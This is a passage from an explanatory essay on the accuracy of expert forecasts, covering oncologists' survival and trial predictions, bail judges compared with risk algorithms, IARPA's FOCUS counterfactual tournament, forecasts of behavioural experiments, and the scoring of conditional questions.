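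These doctors also had training, which seemed to work better than the feedback on trials. They received survival statistics for 21 common cancers and learned to start from those figures, then adjust for the individual patient. The share of correct yes-or-no answers rose from 73% before the training to 84% in the last month. But there was no untrained comparison group, and accuracy was only 74% after the first round of training, so practice or a different mix of patients may explain part of the rise.

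The same doctors seem much worse at saying how long patients will live. Only 26% of their estimates came within a third of the actual time. But the doctors had to state the median survival of a large group of similar patients, and individuals vary widely around any median. *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, an older study of 102 patients with incurable cancer, found that survival in the whole group roughly followed an exponential curve, in which the same fraction of the remaining patients dies each month. If the same holds among similar patients, an estimate of m months counts as accurate for those who live between 0.75m and 1.49m months, and their share is

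$$2^{-0.75} - 2^{-1.49} \approx 0.24$$

A doctor who knew every median exactly would therefore be "accurate" only about 24% of the time. The German doctors' 26% is close to that, though it covers only patients who had died by the end of the study. The oncologists in *Disarming the guarded prognosis* were also well calibrated but imprecise. Exactly half of their patients lived at least as long as the predicted median, but the correlation between predicted and actual survival was only 0.60.

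Doctors sometimes underestimate how long patients will live. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists estimated survival for 200 patients. Of these estimates, 44% were too short and 23% were too long.

Cancer clinicians were poor at predicting which patients would soon die. Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*, analyzed 3,099 answers from 74 clinicians to the question of whether they would be surprised if a patient died within three months. The clinicians answered no, flagging the patient as at risk, for only 30% of the patients who died in that time. Of all the patients they flagged, 35% died, compared with 60% of those flagged by a statistical model set to catch the same share of deaths. The clinicians' AUROC was 0.60, lower than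 that of the experts predicting breast and blood cancer trials, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a yes-or-no answer can't rank patients as finely as a probability. The sample also probably left out the patients the clinicians thought closest to death, because the clinicians answered while ordering a new treatment.

Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, asked 71 neurologists to predict how patients would do on placebo and on treatment in three trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and the nerve disease ALS. Their averaged forecasts scored much worse than a noncommittal forecast for the stroke trial (0.340 against 0.185) and about the same for the other two. Only 18% of the experts beat the noncommittal forecast. Even for specialists, predicting the average outcome of a whole group can be hard.

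Doctors probably predict the course of an illness better than the effect of a treatment. The main evidence is that their survival probabilities can be well calibrated and are reliable when they are very high or very low. This evidence is indirect, since none of these studies compares the same doctors' accuracy on the two tasks.

The way doctors learn is another reason to expect a difference. As with the aspirin and the headache, they can't tell from a patient's recovery how much the treatment contributed, so they mostly learn from experience what usually happens next.

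Hoffmann and Del Mar (2017), in *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests*, reviewed 48 studies of 13,011 clinicians. Where the studies compared expected benefits with a correct answer, most participants were right for only 3 of 28 outcomes. For harms, they were right for 9 of 69. The errors leaned towards intervening:

| | Outcomes with data | Most clinicians guessed too high | Most clinicians guessed too low |
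|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 22 | 7 | 2 |
| Harm | 58 | 3 | 20 |

In *Clinicians often misestimate interventions' harms, benefits*, O'Reilly gives two examples from the review. More than 60% of clinicians overestimated how much antibiotics relieve the pain of tonsillitis, and more than 90% underestimated the risk of fatal cancer from a bone scan.

These clinicians were estimating effects that researchers had already measured, so the review tests what they knew more than how well they could predict. It still suggests that treating patients doesn't by itself teach doctors how large the effects are. Whether doctors tend to overestimate or underestimate is less certain. Neither error had a majority for most outcomes in the table, and British family doctors in *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions* overestimated both benefits and harms.

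### Trials start where experts are unsure

A good objection to using trials as a test of foresight is that forecasters mainly see the cases that are hard to predict. Kimmelman explains in The ASCO Post that a randomised trial is ethical only under "clinical equipoise", meaning the expert community is uncertain whether the new treatment is better than the usual one. Treatments that everyone expects to fail, or to succeed, therefore shouldn't reach a trial.

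Running trials only on treatments with uncertain outcomes can hide a lot of the experts' skill. Suppose experts correctly sort 100 treatments into 40 with a 5% chance of success, 40 with a 50% chance and 20 with a 90% chance. Their AUROC across all 100 would be about 0.86, but it would be 0.5 if only the middle 40 went to trial.

The objection explains the poor discrimination better than the poor Brier scores. An oncologist who knew that trials are close to 50-50 could have forecast 40% or 50% every time and had a better Brier score than the average colleague. Overconfidence was also common among the lead researchers, 22% of whom gave their own trial at least a 90% chance of success. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues point out that such forecasts should be rare if trials have an 80% chance of detecting a realistic effect.

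Equipoise also leaves some room for skill, because it requires uncertainty in the expert community as a whole, not in every member. Experts can still disagree, and the AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.76 suggest that some of their disagreement reflects real knowledge. The trials selected are also not always toss-ups. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* found that 78 of 93 published trials of cancer drugs in China with an adequate comparison treatment (84%) had statistically significant results, compared with 22% of the American trials. Part of the gap may arise because successful trials get published sooner, but a forecaster still has to know which group a trial belongs to in order to use a base rate.

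Whether an approver faces the same difficulty depends on how plans are filtered before review. If a company runs routine database migrations without review and drops any that fail a rehearsal, the engineer who approves the rest sees mostly doubtful cases, as the oncologists did. The engineer may know a lot about databases and still be poor at predicting which of these will succeed. If the engineer instead reviews every migration, including the obviously safe and obviously bad ones, their AUROC may be high even if they are guessing on the difficult ones.

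Committees of experts usually decide which cancer trials to launch, while someone proposing a database migration often decides alone whether to submit it. Proposers withdraw plans whose faults they can see, so the faults that remain are mostly ones they overlooked or thought unimportant. A reviewer who knows different things, such as which reports still read from the old database, may easily spot some of these faults.

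## Judges predicting what a defendant will do if released

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can also set bail, a sum the defendant must put up to go free, and people who can't pay stay in jail. The decision rests mainly on whether the judge predicts that the defendant, if released, would come to court, miss the hearing or commit a new offence. Unlike cancer trials, which go ahead whatever oncologists predict, release needs the judge's approval in advance. If the defendant stays in jail, no one sees what they would have done if released.

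*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that detained defendants practically always appear in court, so court files record attendance even for people who might have fled if released. A careless reader could take this as evidence that the judge was wrong to predict flight. When doctors stop life support, by contrast, the patient's death seems to confirm their prediction.

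Researchers can still learn more about bail than about comas, because courts handle huge numbers of cases and judges work in shifts. In New York City, a defendant gets whichever judge is on duty, so researchers can compare strict and lenient judges who see similar defendants.

### Comparing New York's judges with a prediction model

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of about 1.46 million arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges decided whether to release the defendant in 758,027 of these cases, and released about three-quarters of them. In most of the other cases, the police had let the person go with a ticket to appear in court later, or the case had ended at the first hearing.

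The prediction model consists of many small decision trees. Each tree splits defendants by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have more than a certain number of past arrests, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs were the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race or sex. The researchers trained the model on some of the released defendants, whose behaviour they knew, and tested it on others. The model estimated each defendant's probability of missing court, the risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

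Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were arrested again. The judges may have seen something reassuring about these defendants, but as a group they were still high-risk. Calling the releases mistakes also requires knowing whether safer defendants were jailed.

Suppose a lenient and a strict judge each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The model then ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and we recalculate the results as if the ten riskiest had been jailed. We know whether those ten missed court because they were actually released. If six of them did, removing them leaves 80 released defendants, of whom 12 missed court.

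| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, then the model | 80 | 12 |

Following the model would have meant detaining ten more people than the lenient judge, the same number as the strict judge, but would have prevented six missed hearings instead of three. If three of the five riskiest defendants missed court, detaining only those five extra people would have prevented as many missed hearings as the strict judge's ten extra detentions.

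This comparison doesn't require guessing what anyone who stayed in jail would have done if released. The two groups of 100 only have to be alike, and the lenient judge doesn't have to release everyone the strict judge would. But the model's result benefits from the lenient judge's ten detentions. If lenient judges are unusually good at spotting the worst risks in person, they deserve some of the credit for the result in the last row.

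In the New York data, Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges jailed extra people from the whole range of predicted risk. A judge who ranked defendants as the model did would have added the riskiest first. In the simulation that produced their best-known figures, the model makes every decision, and either crime falls by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail falls by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here means mainly missed court dates, though the researchers report reductions in every category, including violent crime.

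The simulation needs stronger assumptions than the comparison of judges. The model would release some people whom the judges detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The researchers estimated this from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. If judges detained people partly for good reasons that the records omit, this method makes the detained people look safer than they were and overstates the model's gains. The evidence that strict judges choose the wrong people to detain is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gains.

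Comparisons of this kind also provide better evidence about detaining more people than about releasing more. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) re-examines New York's bail judges and considers what would happen if the stricter 90% had to match the release rate of the most lenient tenth. The lenient judges' records show outcomes for the people those judges chose to release, but strict judges meeting a quota might choose different people.

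### Proving that a judge made a mistake

A judge who disagrees with a good model may still be right, so economist Ashesh Rambachan set a stricter standard in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024). By this standard, a judge makes systematic prediction mistakes if accurate beliefs about risk can't explain the judge's decisions, even after allowing for a range of aims and any additional information the judge might have had.

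The test relies on a simple property of sensible decisions. Suppose a judge releases everyone whose chance of missing court is below some threshold τ, and detains the others. The threshold reflects how bad the judge thinks jail is compared with a missed hearing. Any group of released defendants must then have an average risk of at most τ, and any group of detained defendants must have an average risk of at least τ:

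$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{released}, x) \le \tau \le P(\text{miss} \mid \text{detained}, x')$$

Here x and x′ can be any two groups that the judge has no reason to treat differently apart from their risk. The inequality holds whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom. If a group of released defendants misses court more often than a group of detained defendants would have, the judge has ranked people wrongly. No view about the harm of jail can justify that ranking, because swapping some people between the groups would reduce missed hearings without changing the number in jail.

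Court records show how often released defendants miss court. Lenient judges' records can be used to set an upper limit on how often detained defendants would have missed it. For example, suppose lenient judges release 95 of every 100 defendants with clean records, and 10 of the 95 miss court. Even if all five detained defendants would have missed court, the total would be at most 15 in 100. A strict judge who sees 100 similar defendants releases 80, of whom 8 miss court. At most 7 of the 20 people this judge detained would then have missed court, or 35%. If the same judge also releases people with long records, and half of them miss court, the judge fails the test because that rate is higher than 35%.

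This test detects judges' mistakes only when they are large relative to the uncertainty about what detained defendants would have done if released. A judge who passes may still predict badly, so the results are a minimum estimate of judges' mistakes.

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who had made 243,118 decisions between them. They found that five to eight of the judges (20–32%) made systematic mistakes, depending on which characteristics of a defendant the test allowed to affect a judge's aims. These figures are corrected for testing many judges at once, which would otherwise produce some failures by chance. Without the correction, 12 to 14 judges would have counted as making systematic mistakes.

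The share rises to 64% if the judge is trying to prevent any misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest. But this treats a missed hearing and a violent crime as equally bad. When the researchers let judges weigh missed hearings, non-violent crimes and violent crimes separately, the minimum was again 20%. The 20% figure is a better guide to how many judges predict badly, because the 64% may include judges who just care more about violence.

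The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth of the predicted range. The judges underreacted to risk, treating safe and dangerous defendants as more alike than they were. By contrast, the oncologists' forecasts of trials varied too much.

None of the judges failed the test when the researchers looked only at defendants in the middle of the risk range. This doesn't show that judges predict well for those defendants, because when two groups have similar risks, the bounds on how the detained group would have behaved if released are usually too loose to reveal a wrong ranking.

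In a 2022 manuscript, Rambachan compared an algorithm with the judges who made mistakes, using different weightings of unnecessary detention against missed hearings. He found that letting the algorithm decide only those judges' extreme cases would give results at least as good as the judges' own under every weighting he considered, and up to 20% better. Letting it decide all their cases could give results up to 25% worse, depending on the weighting. Both percentages compare worst-case results across what the detained defendants might have done if released.

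All these data predate 2019, when New York greatly restricted when judges can set bail. Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether judges make the same mistakes under the new rules.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

New York's judges never saw the model they were compared with, but judges in many other places see an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies such a system in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The fuller 2023 version covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

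Before deciding, the judge there gets a report that scores the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6, as it is in about 16 of every 100 cases. Judges release about nine of those 16 defendants. Of the 84 the algorithm recommends releasing, about ten end up in jail. So more than half of the defendants in jail are there against the algorithm's recommendation.

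A judge may overrule the algorithm because they predict different behavior or because they are more reluctant to jail people. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm but uses a different cutoff would perform exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

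The comparison again requires outcomes for people whom the judges detained. For each level of the score, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against the share of their released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended a straight line through the points to a release rate of 100%, which estimates the share of all defendants at or below that score who would miss court or be arrested again if released. Some judges release over 95% of defendants, so the line doesn't have to extend far. Without using the differences between strict and lenient judges, the researchers could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges do worse than the algorithm.

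The researchers estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm and 10% do better. On average, judges add 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate, an increase of about 15%. More surprisingly, an estimated 69% of judges do worse than releasing people at random. That figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be 45% or 95%.

The comparison with chance is also the least secure part of the study. Among released defendants, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, but the extended line gives a rate of 14.7% for all defendants. Judges released 83% of defendants, so these figures imply that the other 17% would have had a rate of only about 9%, well below the rate among the people judges thought safe enough to release. That is possible, but a small error in the line would change the 9% figure a lot. If detained defendants were instead as risky as released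 ones with the same recommendation, the overall rate would be between 16% and 17%, and the average judge would do slightly better than chance.

Under the same assumption, the algorithm would still do better than the judges. Releasing everyone it recommended for release, roughly the same share of defendants as the judges released, would give a rate of about 14.4%. The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm is therefore much safer. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered every possible outcome beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

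Most judges did worse than the algorithm, a simple scoring sheet that they had in front of them. It adds up points for items such as past convictions and age at first arrest. It is not especially good, since the misconduct rate under a more sophisticated model was 0.4 percentage points lower.

### What distinguishes the better judges

The differences between judges seem to last. Judges' performance in earlier cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in later cases, after allowing for chance. But the data were too noisy to identify the best 10% individually, so the researchers compared judges who had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm with all the others, whom they call "high-skill". The high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's on average, while the other group's rate was 3.5 points above it.

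Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. The researchers suggest that police work trains people to decide fast, but police experience was the only one of eight characteristics with a clear result, so the result could be chance. The better judges did not overrule the algorithm less often than the others, and they were not more experienced. Sex, race, political party and having a law degree made no clear difference either.

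Both groups used the items in the algorithm's score in nearly the same way. The researchers modeled each group's decisions using only those items, and the two models had almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges did better than their model, so whatever else they considered must have helped, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

The reports given to judges contain many facts that the algorithm ignores. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, but neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports noted a warning sign, such as a threat to a victim, although those warnings did predict misconduct.

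Unrelated cases also affected the weaker judges' decisions. Sometimes a judge heard a case in which the defendant had been arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, but the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

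The two groups also released people on different terms. Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail. Better judges were 9 points more likely to order conditions related to drugs or alcohol, such as treatment, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. These differences make it less clear that the better judges are better at predicting. If treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it may have fewer failures without predicting any more accurately.

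### Other aims and unrecorded facts

All three studies treat judges as trying to prevent a particular outcome, but a judge may have other aims. A judge might release a single mother who is likely to miss a hearing because jailing her would harm her children. A researcher who sees only her record and the missed hearing would count the release as a mistake. Judges may also know things that the records omit. An odd decision could therefore reflect bad prediction, a different aim or better information.

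Kleinberg and colleagues answer that their model would reduce every kind of crime, so a judge's special concern about violence can't explain the whole gap. It would also reduce racial disparities in jailing, so a concern for racial fairness can't explain it either. But they can't rule out concerns that the data don't record, such as a defendant's job or family. Rambachan adds that their comparison pools all the judges, so it is evidence about their predictions only if the judges have the same aims and kinds of private information.

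Rambachan proves that the objection can't be fully answered from decisions and outcomes alone. If every characteristic of a defendant may affect what a judge wants, any pattern of decisions can make sense under some set of aims. The same is true if detained defendants could have behaved in any way after release. His test therefore assumes that only certain characteristics, such as race and age, affect the judge's aims, while others, such as past missed hearings, can affect only the prediction.

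Private information alone can't explain why a judge who predicts accurately would fail this test, but information that changes both the risk and the judge's aims can. For example, the single mother's children make her more likely to miss court and also make jailing her more harmful. Such cases could explain the results only if they were common among the high-risk people whom judges released. They seem unlikely to explain all of the results, but the data don't rule that out.

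The law supports Angelova and colleagues' approach, because judges in the city they studied may consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, and are explicitly instructed to ignore other aims. The researchers also repeated the analysis with different definitions of misconduct, and when they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, the share was at least 74% in every group. Judges who predicted better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

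Judges respond to more than risk, whatever the law says. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that lenient recommendations made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?*, an article on this research, that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that judges worry about being blamed if a released defendant commits a crime, and that a recommendation protects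 them from that blame.

Judges' fear of blame undermines these studies less than it may seem. A judge who is equally cautious with everyone releases fewer people, but Angelova and colleagues compare judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. Rambachan's threshold τ can likewise be as low as the judge likes. Caution distorts the results only when it varies by defendant, for instance if a judge detains people who are accused of shocking crimes but are unlikely to commit another. Such a detention still harms the defendant, but the judge's forecast may have been accurate.

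The objection about unrecorded facts is easier to answer when judges decide from documents. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally made up their minds from the report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes, so a defendant's manner in court can hardly explain the overrides. The researchers could read the same reports. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Utah where judges also made the first decision about release from files alone, and the researchers obtained those files. But the trial randomised only whether the judge saw a risk score. The judge still decided whom to release, so what the detained defendants would have done is unknown, as it is in New York.

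## Forecasters predicting the effect of actions and alternative histories

Computer simulations, unlike real events, can be rerun from the same point with one thing changed. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used such simulations in its FOCUS programme to test how well people answer "what if" questions. Analysts who review an intelligence failure often conclude that a different method would have prevented it. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on how often such conclusions are right.

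### Rerunning history in a simulation

The FOCUS researchers ran each simulation many times with and without a change, and took the average difference as the true effect. Forecasters read what had happened in one run and predicted what would have happened with the change.

Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* gives the fullest account of the first round, held in 2019. One simulation was Civilization V, a strategy game about building empires, with the computer playing every side. In one game the Incas were by far the strongest power after 500 turns, and the forecasters had to judge how they would have fared if the river around their capital had been dry from the start. The other simulations were CritterWorld, about the spread of species; the game ReconBlindChess; and PurplePox, about an epidemic on a fictional island.

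The forecasters knew how the original run had gone, so they could use later evidence, like the engineer who learns on Monday that the network failed on Sunday. Someone deciding in advance whether to approve a migration doesn't have that evidence. The FOCUS results may therefore overstate how well people would judge actions they had to approve in advance.

Four teams competed. Intelligence students at Mercyhurst University formed the control group and got no extra training. The Good Judgment team consisted of 30 "superforecasters", people who had scored in the top 2% in earlier tournaments on world events. The research firm Raytheon BBN recruited members of the public in Dayton, Ohio, and screened them with intelligence and personality tests. Another firm, Charles River Analytics, ran the fourth team.

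The superforecasters usually started from how often something happens in general. Ezra Karger had data from 50 practice games with six empires each, so he counted how often each answer had occurred among the 300 empires before he opened the report. His teammate Elaine Rich condensed the 57-page report into about 200 words. The team then used a version of the Delphi method, in which people forecast alone, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott et al., 2021) describes the Charles River method, in which analysts work out several ways events could have gone before they settle on a forecast.

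The superforecasters scored 0.6 standard deviations above the control group and the Raytheon team scored 0.37 above, while the Charles River team did about as well as the control group. If these are standard deviations of the control group's scores, and those scores follow a bell curve, the superforecasters' result would beat about 73% of the control group and Raytheon's would beat about 64%.

The cause of these gains is unclear. The superforecasters had a strong record before FOCUS began, and Raytheon had screened its recruits, so the gains may be due as much to better forecasters as to better procedures. The scores also compare the teams only with one another. A team can do much better than students and still do worse than someone who always predicts the base rate, as the average oncologist did when forecasting cancer trials.

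In PurplePox, the hardest simulation, forecasters got data for one county and had to predict what would have happened across the whole island if schools had closed early. The superforecasters did best on it. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked with them, told Quartz that epidemiologists who tried the same questions were "way off", but Quartz doesn't report how many took part or how they scored.

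The largest test of counterfactual judgement so far has left little public evidence of how accurate the judgements were. Nobody had published the results when Quartz wrote about the programme in 2020. A later IARPA summary mentions that hundreds of people made predictions but gives no accuracy figures, and no full set of scores appears to have come out since.

### Averaging several forecasts

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, reports one finding from the Raytheon team. Participants worked in threes for 12 hours over six days. Each person studied the background material, built a causal model with at least five factors, and made a first forecast. They made a final forecast after discussing their disagreements with the team. Each team answered 18 questions, six for each of three changes to a simulated game.

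The researchers then tried ten ways of combining the forecasts and compared each with a plain average of the final ones. The best method, averaging each person's first and final forecasts before combining the team's forecasts, lowered the error score by 0.0066. Including the first forecasts helped even though the final ones came after more thought and discussion. Widmer and colleagues point out that people had done most of their causal analysis before the first forecast.

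Averaging helps because errors in different directions partly cancel. For squared errors the gain is exact. If the forecasts p<sub>i</sub> have the average p̄, and y is what happened, then

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

Suppose two engineers put the chance that a migration will fail at 20% and 60%, and it succeeds. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The average of their forecasts, 40%, has a squared error of 0.16. The 0.04 reduction equals the variance of the two forecasts. An averaged forecast can never have a larger squared error than the forecasters have on average, but it can have a larger one than the best forecaster. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share.

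Weighting people by their confidence barely helped the team in the Raytheon data (a gain of 0.0009). Weighting them by how accurately they had judged the factual outcomes made the team slightly worse, by 0.0019. If the second result held up, it would mean people who are good at judging what did happen aren't necessarily good at judging what would have happened. But the differences are tiny and the poster gives no margins of error, so I would treat even the main finding as only a plausible hint.

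Discussion is a less reliable way to combine judgements than people think. Quartz describes another study by Mellers and colleagues, in which people estimated quantities such as countries' populations, talked in a group, and estimated again. They nearly always thought the discussion had helped, but more than 40% of the discussions did not improve the group's average estimate. Discussion helped when the most confident members knew the most, but when they knew the least, the others adopted their errors.

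The formula is also relevant to choosing a team. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* compares two imaginary pairs of forecasters on the war in Ukraine. The first pair has excellent track records, and both members believe military strength deters aggression. The second pair has weaker records, but one member thinks wars result from mutual misperception instead. The second pair will have more spread to subtract. Whether that makes up for their larger individual errors depends on how much the shared theory misleads the first pair.

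### How experts' theories shape the histories they accept

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who worked on the superforecasters' side of FOCUS, had spent years studying how experts argue about alternative histories. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) called them "the elusive control groups in policy debates". Believing that a policy worked means believing that things would have gone worse without it, and experts base their picture of that alternative on what they already believe.

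In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes asking specialists to rate the plausibility of alternative histories of the Soviet Union. Compared with experts on the right, experts on the left found it more plausible that Soviet communism would have become milder if the party had removed Stalin early on, and that the Cold War would have ended in the same way without Ronald Reagan. Someone who thinks the Soviet system was brutal by nature would expect a different leader to change little, and would think it took outside pressure to bring the system down.

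This could be consistent reasoning, since a theory of how states behave should affect what you think would have happened. Tetlock therefore also tested for double standards by asking experts to imagine that historians had found documents in the Kremlin archives that supported one side of such a dispute. Experts found more fault with the research when the documents went against their own view, even though the described methods were the same.

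In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts how likely it had been, at various points in the Cuban missile crisis, that the crisis would end peacefully, and how likely that it would end in something worse. The two answers should add up to 100%. But when experts first considered the worse endings one by one, such as a local war or a nuclear exchange, they gave those endings more probability in total, and the sums could exceed 100%. Experts with a flexible style of thinking were more prone to this than those who explained history with one big theory, who were more inclined to dismiss the idea that things had nearly gone differently.

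An engineer asked to list every way a migration could corrupt the orders may likewise estimate a higher risk than one asked for a single number. The list may still be worth making, because the single number may have been too low. Tetlock's studies can show that experts were inconsistent or judged evidence by a double standard, but not which alternative history was correct, since nobody knows whether a milder Soviet Union was possible.

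### Predicting the results of experiments on behaviour

Randomised experiments supply correct answers to check forecasts against, at least for averages. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid 9,861 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under 18 conditions. Some workers earned money for each batch of presses, while others earned money for charity, competed for a ranking, or got nothing extra. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15.

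The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by about 95 presses, or 5% of a typical result. Individual experts missed by about 170 presses on average, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Professors were no more accurate than junior researchers, and highly cited researchers were no more accurate than others.

The experts also shared some mistakes, which averaging their forecasts does not remove. Workers paid one cent per thousand presses made about 1,880 presses, compared with 1,520 for workers who got no extra pay. The average forecast was only about 1,660, because many experts thought such a tiny payment would discourage people.

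Academic experts' forecasts were closer to the actual numbers than those of students and online workers, but the experts were no better at ranking the conditions. Someone who guesses 300 presses too high for every condition still ranks them all correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several plans, but not to decide whether any of them is worth carrying out.

Forecasters have often overestimated the size of effects outside the laboratory. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers all 126 trials, involving 23 million people, run by two American "nudge units", teams that help governments influence behaviour with small changes such as reminders and simpler letters. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute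 about 70% of this gap to journals' preference for striking results, which matters most when trials are small.

In an earlier version of the study, most forecasters overestimated the nudge units' effects, while people who worked in nudge units were almost perfectly calibrated. This is probably because the staff had seen all of their trials, including the disappointing ones, while academics who read journals see only a selection. An academic can therefore have plenty of experience and still get the base rate wrong, like a judge who learns only about released defendants.

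Forecasters had the most trouble predicting the results of the gym megastudy. In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists designed the programmes, 45% of which increased weekly visits by a statistically significant amount, between 9% and 27%. The best programme offered a bonus worth nine cents for returning after a missed workout.

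The researchers described the programmes to outsiders, including public health academics, applied behavioural science practitioners and members of the public, and asked them to predict the effects. The forecasts were about nine times too high on average. They also had practically no correlation with the measured effects, so the outsiders failed to predict which programmes would work better than others.

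The forecasters' error about the size of the effects is hard to excuse, but their poor ranking of the programmes is weaker evidence against them, because each programme had only about 1,100 participants and most of the effects were small. Some of the differences between the measured effects must be due to chance, which no one can predict. If chance accounts for half of the variation, even a perfect forecaster would have an expected correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. A forecaster with a true correlation of 0.4 would be expected to get about 0.28, and with 54 programmes, a result near zero would be about two standard errors below that. The study therefore makes strong ranking skill very unlikely, but it could have missed modest skill.

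The key-pressing experiment was easier to forecast, partly because its conditions differed widely, from no pay to ten cents per hundred presses, so there was more real variation to predict. Its forecasters also had three results from the same task, while the gym forecasters had to work out for themselves how much a text message or a few cents changes behavior. An approver who knows how a handful of similar plans turned out is closer to the position of the key-pressing forecasters.

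### Questions that begin with "if"

Organisers of forecasting tournaments and betting markets can ask conditional questions about an action, such as "If the county closes its schools, will its hospitals be overwhelmed by March?" If the county closes its schools, the organisers score the forecasts in the usual way. If it doesn't, they normally drop the question and refund any bets.

Dropping it is the only way to get an honest answer without knowing what would have happened. Suppose the organisers counted every unmet condition as a "no". Anyone who expected the schools to stay open would then do well to forecast a low number, whatever they thought about hospitals. When unmet conditions don't count, the expected penalty for a forecast p is

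$$P(X)\; E\left[(p-Y)^2 \mid X\right]$$

where X means that the schools close and Y is 1 if the hospitals are overwhelmed and 0 otherwise. The forecaster minimises this by stating the true probability of Y given X. But P(X) multiplies the whole penalty, so if closure has a 5% chance, a careless forecast costs a twentieth of what it would cost if closure were certain. Forecasters then have little reason to work hard on exactly those actions that decision-makers are likely to refuse.

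Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can differ from the effect of the action, for the same reason that vitamin D looks more protective than it is. Invented numbers for the schools example show how large the difference can be. Half the epidemics are severe and half are mild. Counties close schools in 80% of severe epidemics and 20% of mild ones. Closing schools always lowers the chance of overwhelmed hospitals by ten percentage points.

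| | Severe epidemic | Mild epidemic | Among counties that chose this | If every county had to do this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools closed | 50% | 10% | 42% | 30% |
| Schools open | 60% | 20% | 28% | 40% |

A well-calibrated forecaster answers 42% if the schools close and 28% if they stay open. An approver who reads these as effects will think that closing schools makes things worse by 14 points, when it makes them better by ten. The difference lies in how the two calculations weight the severity z:

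$$P(Y \mid X)=\sum_z P(Y \mid X,z)\,P(z \mid X)$$

$$P(Y \mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y \mid X,z)\,P(z)$$

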